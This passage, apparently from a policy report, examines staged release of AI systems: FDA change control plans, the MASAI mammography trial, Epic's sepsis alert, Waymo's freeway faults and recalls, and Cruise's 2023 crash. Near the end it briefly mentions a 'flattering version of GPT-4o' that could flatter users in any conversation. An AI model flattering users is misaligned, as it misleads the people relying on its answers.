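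Requiring trials before approval suits a hip implant, which stays the same afterward. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the rules are designed for devices that stay largely unchanged, while AI developers expect to keep improving their software. If every improvement needs a new application, hospitals may keep using an old version while a better one awaits approval.

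### Approving changes before they exist

The FDA's solution is the predetermined change control plan. In its original application, a company describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes later without applying again. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022 as section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

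FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts:

- **Description of modifications.** The company lists the specific changes it plans to make and how the changed device should perform.
- **Modification protocol.** It explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test each change and release it, and what results a new version has to achieve.
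- **Impact assessment.** It weighs the benefits and risks of the planned changes and says how it will reduce the risks.

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a program analyses photographs of skin lesions to help primary care clinicians make a diagnosis. The company tested the program with one camera, and its plan covers extending it to smartphones and tablets with cameras that meet a minimum specification. If two new phones meet the specification and the program works equally well on them, the company can add them without a new application, but it has to update the labelling and tell users.

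The company would need a new application to switch to heat-sensing cameras, because the plan does not mention them. It would also need one to offer the program directly to patients and have it refer them to a dermatologist, because the plan does not cover the risks of use without a clinician.

A company also has to follow its own protocol. In another example, a company retrains its ventilator software as planned but has to apply again because it checks the results against a different reference standard from the one it had promised. This rule makes it harder for a company to choose a test after seeing which one the new version passes. Utah's contract with Doctronic lacks this protection because it lists measures without passing scores.

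Small losses can add up over several updates. Suppose a program detects 90 percent of dangerous lesions, and each version is allowed to be up to two percentage points worse than the one before. After five updates it could detect only 80 percent, although every update passed. If the company compares each version with the original, the minimum stays at 88 percent. The FDA uses the original device as the baseline in its example of a hospital monitoring alarm.

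Companies have begun to update devices under plans approved in advance. Fibresolve is software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Fibresolve's plan required an updated version to meet the same targets for overall accuracy as the original and to do no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients.

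The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) keeps the same three parts. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* points out that a plan does not let a company add new uses or replace its model without restriction. This limit could be a problem for a device built on another company's LLM. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT 21 months after launching it there, and a device maker could hardly have described the replacement in advance.

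Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found plans for only 43 (5.4 percent) of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that the researchers called this a possible missed opportunity but had not identified what was holding companies back. One obstacle may be that a company has to know its future changes well enough to set pass marks for them. Some devices may also never change enough to need a plan, so the 5.4 percent figure does not show how many improvements the rules are delaying.

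### Authorisation often comes without a trial

Drug companies usually have to run trials before they can sell a drug, but most makers of AI devices do not. They can use a route called 510(k), which usually doesn't require a trial in patients. The company instead shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports on a study of 1,357 authorised AI devices, of which 2.5 percent had a link to a registered prospective trial. Researchers had evaluated only three of the devices for clinical effectiveness.

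Companies still discover faults after release. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of 950 devices, 60 of which were involved in 182 recalls. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement, and about 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Patients who use a newly authorised device may be taking part in an unplanned first stage of deployment.

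### A Swedish trial in three steps

Breast screening is one of the few areas where the use of AI has been tested in a large randomised trial. Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram (a breast X-ray) every 18 months to two years, and two radiologists normally read each one. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether AI could safely reduce the radiologists' workload. It enrolled 105,934 women at four sites between April 2021 and December 2022.

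*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes a trial of AI in mammogram screening. After each mammogram, a computer randomly assigned the images to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave the images a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read images that scored 1 to 9, about 92 percent of the total, and two read those that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas on images that scored 8 or more. Radiologists always decided whether to call a woman back for more tests.

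The researchers' immediate worry was that a single reader would miss cancers that a second would have caught. Ordinary screening was finding about five cancers per 1,000 women, and the researchers could stop the trial if the rate in the AI group fell to three. When they checked after enrolling 80,000 women, screening had found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it, so the trial continued. Radiologists had done 44 percent fewer readings in the AI group, and the false-alarm rate was 1.5 percent in both groups.

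Even a careful trial exposes people to risk. If detection had fallen from five to three per 1,000, screening would have missed about 80 extra cancers among the 40,000 women in the AI group by the time of this check. Throughout the trial, the researchers monitored how many women radiologists called back, because a drop could have been an earlier warning.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported results for all the women. Screening found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it. The detection rate was 29 percent higher with AI (95 percent confidence interval 9 to 51 percent), with no clear increase in false alarms.

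Finding more cancers does not always help patients, because some tumours would never have caused symptoms and treating those does only harm. The AI group had 68 in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, and the control group had 45. About half of the increase was in high-grade cancers and none in the lowest grade, which makes overdiagnosis less of a concern but does not rule it out.

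The trial's main result took longest because it counted interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of the last one. They tend to have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or about 82 cases compared with 93.

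MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed mainly to show that AI-supported reading was not much worse than double reading. The researchers decided beforehand to accept at most 20 percent more interval cancers in return for the lighter workload. The trial estimated 12 percent fewer, with a confidence interval from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. AI-supported reading met the criterion because 18 percent is below the 20 percent limit. But the interval also includes no change, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

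| Measure | With AI | Double reading | What the trial showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | 44% fewer with AI |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | Higher with AI |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% | Higher with AI |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | No worse, within the 20% limit |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% | No difference |

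Sensitivity here is the number of cancers that screening found divided by the total number of cancers. With AI, that is 338 out of 420 (338 + 82), or 80.5 percent. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared.

The gain in sensitivity is hard to interpret. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Two randomly assigned groups of this size should have had similar numbers of cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have been found within two years without AI. Some may have been dangerous cancers that AI helped find early, and others may never have caused harm, but both kinds raise the sensitivity figure. If early detection explains the difference, later screening rounds should find fewer cancers in the AI group.

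The reduced workload is easier to interpret and matters in countries short of radiologists. MASAI's planned outcomes did not include deaths from breast cancer.

### A newer version by the time the results arrived

The MASAI trial's final results came almost five years after it began. The trial had tested version 1.7 of Transpara, whose maker had since produced version 2.1. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the two on past mammograms. The newer version gave the highest risk score to 93.5 percent of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1 percent for the older one. For interval cancers, where MASAI's own result was least certain, the newer version did no better, at 44.5 percent compared with 45.0 percent.

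Under MASAI's procedure, the newer version would send more of the detectable cancers to a second radiologist. It would probably do at least as well as version 1.7, but that prediction is based on old images, which cannot show how radiologists would behave after seeing the new scores.

Lång and colleagues planned for this problem by storing the trial's mammograms, so that researchers can run updated programs on them and compare the answers with what happened to the women. This could reveal a serious decline before a new version reaches patients, at much less cost than another five-year trial. They also want clinics to monitor the program once it is in use.

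### Epic's sepsis alert

In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, released a model for predicting sepsis. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted the model by the time researchers at the University of Michigan published a large outside test in 2021.

Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and their colleagues tested the Epic sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model missed 67 percent of the sepsis cases and raised alerts for 18 percent of hospitalised patients, according to *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, a summary from NHLBI, the US government institute that supported the research. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports the same result as a sensitivity of 33 percent and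 adds that 12 percent of alerts were correct.

Of 1,000 hospitalisations, about 66 would involve sepsis. The model would raise an alert for about 180, of which 22 would involve sepsis. Staff would have to check eight patients to find one with sepsis, and would get no warning about the other 44 sepsis cases.

Epic had reported an area under the curve of 76 to 83 percent for the model, while the Michigan researchers found 63 percent. This measure is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it, so guessing would give 50 percent.

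In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh blamed the way Epic had developed the model. Epic had identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A prediction could therefore count as correct even if a doctor had already noticed the sepsis. The Michigan researchers excluded scores from after the clinician had acted.

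Epic disputed the study, Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Singh said only that the two groups had defined sepsis differently, not that Epic's analysis was mistaken. The Michigan definition is more useful to a hospital, since an alert does little good after treatment has started. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests in which the area under the curve ranged from 47 percent, slightly worse than guessing, to 83 percent.

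A hospital could have found the problem before release by running the model silently for a few weeks, as Penda did in shadow mode. Michigan had about 250 sepsis cases a month, so collecting 100 would have taken about 12 days. If the model caught 33 of those 100, its true sensitivity would probably be between 24 and 42 percent, enough to show that it was missing most cases.

### The second version of the alert

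Epic released version 2 of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. It uses a clinical definition of sepsis, and Epic trains it on each hospital's own patients, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains. Both changes addressed weaknesses that outside researchers had found in the first version.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Version 1 ran silently in the background, which allowed a direct comparison. The researchers set each model to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases:

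| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 65–84% | 82–92% |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

Version 2 was better at every site, but staff still face many false alarms. The model calculates a new score every 15 minutes, so the same patient can trigger repeated alerts. If every score above the threshold triggered an alert, staff would receive 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for eight hours, which reduces the number of alerts but does not make them more accurate.

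The model also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the test excluded 10 to 30 percent of sepsis cases, depending on the site. At Michigan, catching 60 percent of the remaining cases means catching about 42 percent of all cases. But the excluded patients had sepsis within an hour of arriving, so an alert might have added little.

Each hospital needs its own test of the alert score. The cutoff that caught 60 percent of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had used Emory's cutoff, it would have missed many more patients. The study was not designed to show whether the alerts saved lives.

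Epic's second version is a good example of learning from one release to the next, but the learning was slow, and hundreds of hospitals had already adopted the first version. In August 2025, almost three years after version 2 came out, 95 healthcare organisations were using it and more than 100 were still using version 1.

### Software outside device review

Singh thought the Michigan results showed that clinical software needs more regulation. But section 520(o) of the same Act limits what the FDA can review by excluding some software from the definition of a medical device.

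One exclusion covers general wellness software, which encourages healthy habits and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. Another covers decision support software for health professionals. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and the professional must be able to check the basis for a recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

The FDA revised its guidance on both exclusions in January 2026. It said it did not intend to enforce device rules against decision-support software that offers a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. It also allowed some wearables that estimate blood pressure to count as wellness products if their makers do not offer them for diagnosis or treatment.

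A program that reads mammograms is still a device because it analyses images. One that reads a doctor's notes, suggests a diagnosis and shows the basis for it may fall outside review. ChatGPT Health cannot rely on the exclusion for decision support when it advises patients, but OpenAI says the product is not for diagnosis or treatment. Epic's sepsis alert seems a poor fit for the exclusion, since a nurse who sees a score rise from 20 to 40 may have no practical way to find out why.

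The decision-support exclusion relies on clinicians to catch the software's mistakes, which Penda's clinicians did not always do. Still, software can have good evidence without device review. AI Consult went through a randomised trial, unlike most FDA-authorised AI devices.

### Planned changes in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule about planned changes. If a company substantially modifies a high-risk AI system, it has to repeat the conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the law's requirements. It doesn't have to repeat the assessment for changes that it defined in advance and documented in the original one.

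*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how much detail a company has to give about future changes, and that the Act's concept of a substantial modification has no direct equivalent in the EU's medical device law. A company might therefore be free to make a change under one law but need a new assessment under the other.

Companies now have longer to resolve this. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Those safety rules still apply in the meantime.

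### The price of waiting for evidence

Review can delay useful improvements as well as harmful ones. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a paper from a society of surgeons, warns of bottlenecks if companies lack good plans for changes. MASAI's results can be used to estimate the benefit lost by waiting in breast screening.

At MASAI's rates, a programme that screens 100,000 women a year would save about 92,000 readings a year by using AI. That is roughly one radiologist's working year at 50 readings an hour. Screening would also find about 140 more cancers a year. The programme could have known both figures by March 2025, but not whether interval cancers would increase. The final results imply a change of between 62 fewer and 32 more interval cancers a year, with a best estimate of 21 fewer.

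If the programme had waited ten months for those results, it would have had to do about 77,000 more readings and would have missed the chance to find about 117 cancers sooner. Nobody yet knows how many of the women with those cancers would have benefited from earlier detection. Waiting would have been reasonable in a country with enough radiologists, but a country with long queues for screening had a good case for starting at a few clinics in 2025 and keeping double reading at the others. This staged start would also have produced more evidence about interval cancers.

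The case for waiting was much stronger with Epic's first model. A silent test would have delayed the alerts by only a few weeks, and patients would have lost little because the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Without that test, staff spent time checking false alarms, and some may have been falsely reassured when no alert appeared. The Michigan study did not measure how many patients this harmed.

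A hospital can test a model's accuracy on old records or by running it silently, without showing clinicians the output, so there is seldom a good reason to release it before checking. Evidence about patient outcomes takes longer to gather, and it may be worth starting with a small release before all of it is in, with monitoring and a way to roll back. In nonbinding guidance, the FDA suggests that companies address monitoring and rollback in their change plans.

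## Waymo's driverless cars

A hospital can run a sepsis model without showing its alerts to staff, then compare the alerts with what later happened to patients. A car's software is harder to test this way because other drivers react to what the car does, so at some point the developer has to let the software drive.

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. It has expanded the service in stages, giving the cars more autonomy and adding cities and types of road. No federal agency approves such software before passengers use it, so Waymo has mostly decided for itself when each stage was safe enough to begin.

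### From safety drivers to freeways

Waymo began in 2009 as a Google project with a safety driver in every car, ready to take over. This safeguard works only if the driver pays attention. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at a phone.

In 2017, Waymo began sending cars through the suburbs of Phoenix with no one in the driver's seat. The first passengers were its own employees. It opened a driverless service to the public there in 2020, then expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a limited scale, Austin in 2024, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). IIHS, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, is a nonprofit that car insurers fund.

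Waymo now moves through the stages much faster in new cities. It first drives with a specialist at the wheel, then carries only employees, then people from an interest list, and finally anyone with the app. In Dallas and Houston, the interest-list stage lasted from February to August 2026. In that time, nearly 150,000 people rode in Dallas and more than 100,000 in Houston.

Waymo left freeways until last. Its employees began taking driverless rides on Phoenix freeways in January 2024, and the public followed in November 2025. Starting with employees means that the first passengers know what they are agreeing to, but it doesn't inform or protect people in other vehicles.

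Before each software release, Waymo checks the system against its own acceptance criteria. It also writes a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the cars do not pose an unreasonable risk. Some of the evidence comes from simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which Waymo's software replaced one of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is a good test of whether the software avoids human mistakes, but it cannot reveal mistakes that no human driver would make.

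States add their own requirements. California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. A company has to report its crashes and certify that it has tested its cars and considers them safe, but the state sets no maximum crash rate. Arizona, where the driverless service began, relies mostly on written statements from the company. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, acts mainly after release, by overseeing recalls and, since 2021, requiring crash reports.

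### The first 271 million miles

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same places:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
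| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

At human drivers' injury-crash rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about 1,023 injury crashes, but they were in about 182. Waymo bases its statement that at least 841 people avoided injuries on this difference. This estimate assumes that an average human driver would otherwise have driven all those miles.

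To build its comparator, Waymo starts with police records of crashes and official estimates of miles driven in the counties it serves. It keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It then gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because dense areas have more crashes per mile.

Waymo counts vehicles in crashes rather than crashes. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but two vehicles in a crash, or one per 100 miles. A company reporting on its own fleet divides the number of its cars in crashes by the miles they drove, so the human rate has to be calculated the same way. Otherwise human drivers would look almost twice as safe as they are.

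Police never hear about an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes, so Waymo's last step is to raise the human rate to allow for them. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74 percent instead of 82. Waymo makes no such adjustment for airbag crashes or serious injuries and still finds reductions at least as large, so underreporting cannot explain much of its advantage.

The average driver is also a fairly weak benchmark, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. Waymo says it lacks the data to compare its cars with taxis or with sober drivers alone. A study of insurance claims by the reinsurer Swiss Re, done with Waymo, partly addresses the problem by also comparing Waymo with people driving recent models. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than that group.

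The benefit varies by city, from 65 percent fewer injury crashes in Los Angeles to 90 percent fewer in San Francisco. More than half of the 1,023 expected crashes come from San Francisco, where human drivers have the highest crash rate. The benefit might be smaller in a new city with safer drivers.

### Who has checked the numbers

Waymo did this analysis itself. Its researchers published the methods in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the crash list and mileage and repeat the calculation.

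In July 2026, IIHS published an independent comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers, based on federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed duplicates and incidents that were not really crashes, then kept only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The injury figure is very close to Waymo's own.

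The agreement is strong evidence that the cars are safer on city streets, but the results were less favorable in some cities. IIHS found only 35 percent fewer crashes in San Francisco, and 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small. Both studies also rely on mileage figures that Waymo publishes voluntarily. Its competitors do not publish theirs, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. IIHS concluded that the federal data are not good enough for continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

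### How many miles it takes to compare deaths

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. The American rate was about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, the chance of driving n miles without a death is

e^(−0.0000000109 × n)

This falls to 5 percent when n is about 275 million. The rule of three gives the same figure. If a fleet drives 275 million miles without a death, we can be 95 percent confident that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

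A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12 and a half years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving before release. Waymo's cars now accumulate miles much faster than that fleet would. Its previous update, Waymo (2026), covered 220 million miles up to March, so its cars now drive about 50 million miles a quarter.

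By June 2026 Waymo was within four million miles of RAND's figure, but it had not met RAND's test, because the calculation allows for no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a row of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. Waymo's car did nothing wrong, but the death counts because the human death rate includes deaths regardless of who was at fault. With one death, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles, and with two to about 580 million.

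The national rate is also a poor benchmark for cars that drive mostly on city streets. Waymo says its cars have not yet driven enough to compare deaths separately. For now, the best substitute is the serious-injury figure, which includes deaths but is based on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with 58 expected.

### Lives lost by waiting

RAND's second study, *The Enemy of Good* (2017), examines what society loses by waiting for better evidence or better cars. Kalra and David Groves compared allowing driverless cars once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. Early release saved more lives in nearly all of the hundreds of possible futures they modeled, and over several decades the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives.

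The result depends heavily on how the cars improve. Suppose driverless cars cover 10 billion miles a year, a distance on which human drivers would cause about 109 deaths. The numbers in this example are invented, apart from the death rate. Cars that are 10 percent safer than human drivers would save about 11 lives a year, and cars 90 percent safer would save about 98. If the safer cars will arrive in five years regardless, releasing the less safe cars now saves about 55 lives over those five years. If real-world driving teaches developers enough to bring the safer cars forward by a year, the total rises to about 142.

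Most of the benefit in that example comes from learning, which can also be set back. If an early crash frightens the public and a ban delays the better cars by a year, early release leads to 98 deaths and prevents 55. Kalra and Groves's conclusion is therefore most likely to hold for a company that improves quickly and keeps regulators' trust.

The two RAND studies are also hard to apply together. A regulator that wanted to allow cars once they were 10 percent safer than human drivers would need more than 50 billion miles of driving to confirm that difference in deaths. Confirming it in injury crashes, which are much more common, would take about 200 million miles. Waymo's fleet passed that distance early in 2026, but by then millions of people had long been riding in its cars.

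Waymo's reductions in crashes are so large that the choice between slightly safer cars and nearly perfect ones hardly arose. By the company's figures, its cars prevent about three injury crashes for every million miles they drive in place of average human drivers. This is a strong argument for continuing to expand service on roads like those where Waymo collected the data.

### The school bus fault

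American drivers have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for a bus and then drove on before the bus had finished its stop.

The fault came from a release dated 20 August that improved how Waymo's software predicted what other road users would do. The software had long included features to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and these had worked without causing this problem. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting behind a school bus as being in the bus's way, and moved the car.

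NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's chronology. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October. On 30 October, Waymo decided to correct the fault outside its normal release schedule, and all 3,067 affected cars had the correction by 17 November. The cars had received 12 traffic citations but had not hit anyone.

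Monitoring worked to the extent that Waymo noticed a change in its cars' behaviour before any child was hurt. But the cars kept passing buses for more than five weeks before Waymo decided on a fix, and it took nearly three more weeks to reach every car. Waymo could have kept its cars off school bus routes at the start and end of the school day, or restored the earlier software. Austin's school district reported more violations after the update, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation in January 2026.

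### Closed freeway lanes

A fault on freeways proved harder to fix. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars received information about planned closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a post by a passenger in one such incident, who said he "felt utterly helpless" as his car went through the cones.

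NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two causes for the May incidents. Some cars had not recognised the construction zone, and some had given too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day. In June it updated the software so that cars recognise construction zones better and slow down when they might be in one. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June.

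The new software did not solve the problem. Waymo's cars entered closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

The cars entered closures 13 times in 38 days in the spring and 11 times in 40 days in the autumn. These similar counts aren't enough to tell whether the June update helped, because the cars may have passed many more closures in the autumn. The June recall report doesn't state how many closures the cars handled correctly. For this fault, closures are a better measure of exposure than miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need them to pass about 3,000 without entering any.

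Waymo can gather much of that evidence without carrying passengers. It can build a construction zone with cones on a test track. Real ones are common, and a specialist at the wheel can stop a car that heads into one.

### Why the average did not show it

Waymo's crash data barely reflect the two faults, because none of the school bus incidents or the autumn freeway entries led to a collision. The comparison with human drivers also leaves out freeways, where Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a useful result, so its 82 percent figure is not evidence about freeway driving.

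Waymo also combines the miles driven with all its past software. If the injury crash rate had doubled between April and June 2026, the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82 percent to 79, and a reader of the headline figure would hardly notice. Waymo says splitting the data into shorter periods would make the results less certain. That is true for rare crashes, but 50 million miles a quarter is enough to detect a doubling of injury crashes.

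A rare fault can add few deaths to the total and still be unacceptable to the people it endangers. Suppose each entry into a construction zone has a 1 percent chance of killing a worker. The 24 entries would then have caused 0.24 deaths on average, far fewer than the lives the cars may have saved elsewhere, and there would be a 79 percent chance that nobody had died so far. But road workers bear the risk, while most of the benefit goes to other people.

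### California's freeway bar

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that an officer had to swerve in front of the Waymo.

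California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It called their freeway operations an "imminent hazard" because the cars had repeatedly entered active work zones (Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026)). The order covers both carrying passengers and testing without a driver (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026)). It will stay in force until Waymo shows that it has corrected the fault.

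Waymo then also stopped driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. This was the right response, since its cars run the same software in every city, but it came late. In May, Waymo had restricted freeway driving a day after the incidents, but in November its cars were still entering closed lanes three days after the encounter with the Highway Patrol.

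On 20 November, Waymo announced two more recalls. In the car industry, a recall is a formal report of a safety defect and a plan to correct it. Waymo owns all of its cars and can usually send them new software, so no customer has to bring one to a garage. Its recalls since late 2025 show how it has dealt with each fault:

| Recall | Fault | Vehicles | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | New software, before the recall |
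| May 2026 | Driving onto flooded roads | 3,791 | At first, limits on driving in some weather and new maps |
| June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Freeway restrictions, then new software |
| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No driverless freeway driving; no final fix yet |
| November 2026 | Not staying stopped for police hand signals | 4,488 | New software, before the recall |

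The flood recall dealt with a fault that made cars slow down but not always stop for deep water on faster roads (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026)). As with the freeway faults, Waymo first kept its cars away from the conditions they handled badly and left the permanent fix for later. This is a kind of rollback limited to certain places, and it is possible because a car can use a map to detect whether it is about to join a freeway. It would not have worked for the flattering version of GPT-4o, which could flatter a user in any conversation.

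California did not stop Waymo's city service, which continued throughout. Waymo's figures imply that a nationwide shutdown would have led to about 155 more injury crashes per quarter if average human drivers had replaced every mile. The real number would be lower, because the cars drive some miles empty and some passengers would have walked or taken a train. Even so, stopping only freeway service fits the evidence well, because the cars had repeatedly failed on freeways and Waymo had no published comparison with human drivers there.

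At the end of November, the freeway ban and the nationwide pause were still in place. Waymo continued to test on freeways with specialists at the wheel. The DMV wants proof that the driverless cars can reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, but it has not published a pass mark or a date for a decision.

### Cruise in 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human driver there hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

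Cruise met the DMV the next day. According to the DMV, Cruise showed it video of the first impact but did not disclose that the car had then moved again. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars because it considered the cars unsafe and because Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide two days later.

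Cruise said it had shown the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that employees had tried to play it for officials over a poor internet connection, and had not mentioned the dragging because they expected officials to see it in the video. The firm also criticised Cruise's hostile attitude to regulators. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million federal penalty for incomplete crash reports and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false one.

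Cruise corrected the technical fault fairly quickly, recalling 950 cars by early November and changing how the software responded after a collision. But the DMV could no longer rely on what Cruise told it about its cars. When a regulator learns of faults mainly from the company and can't trust its reports, it cannot safely let the company continue on a smaller scale. Cruise lost its whole driverless service, a heavier restriction than Waymo's loss of freeway access in 2026.

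Cruise resumed driving in 2024 with people at the wheel, but never again carried paying passengers without a driver. That December, General Motors stopped funding Cruise's driverless taxis, citing the cost and growing competition, and moved the work to driver assistance in private cars.

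## Powerful general models released first to a few users

Waymo could keep its cars off freeways, but a general-purpose model that is good at finding security flaws has no such boundary between safe and dangerous uses. An engineer trying to repair a hospital's software and an extortionist trying to shut the hospital down might both ask the model to find weaknesses in that software. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) illustrates the problem with the request "find vulnerabilities in my code".

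A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make software do what its owner did not intend. An attacker writes an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw, while a defender writes a patch to remove it. Both have to find the flaw first, so a model that is better at finding flaws helps them both. Blocking all requests to find flaws would leave a hospital's software vulnerable, but answering all of them would also help someone trying to extort the hospital.

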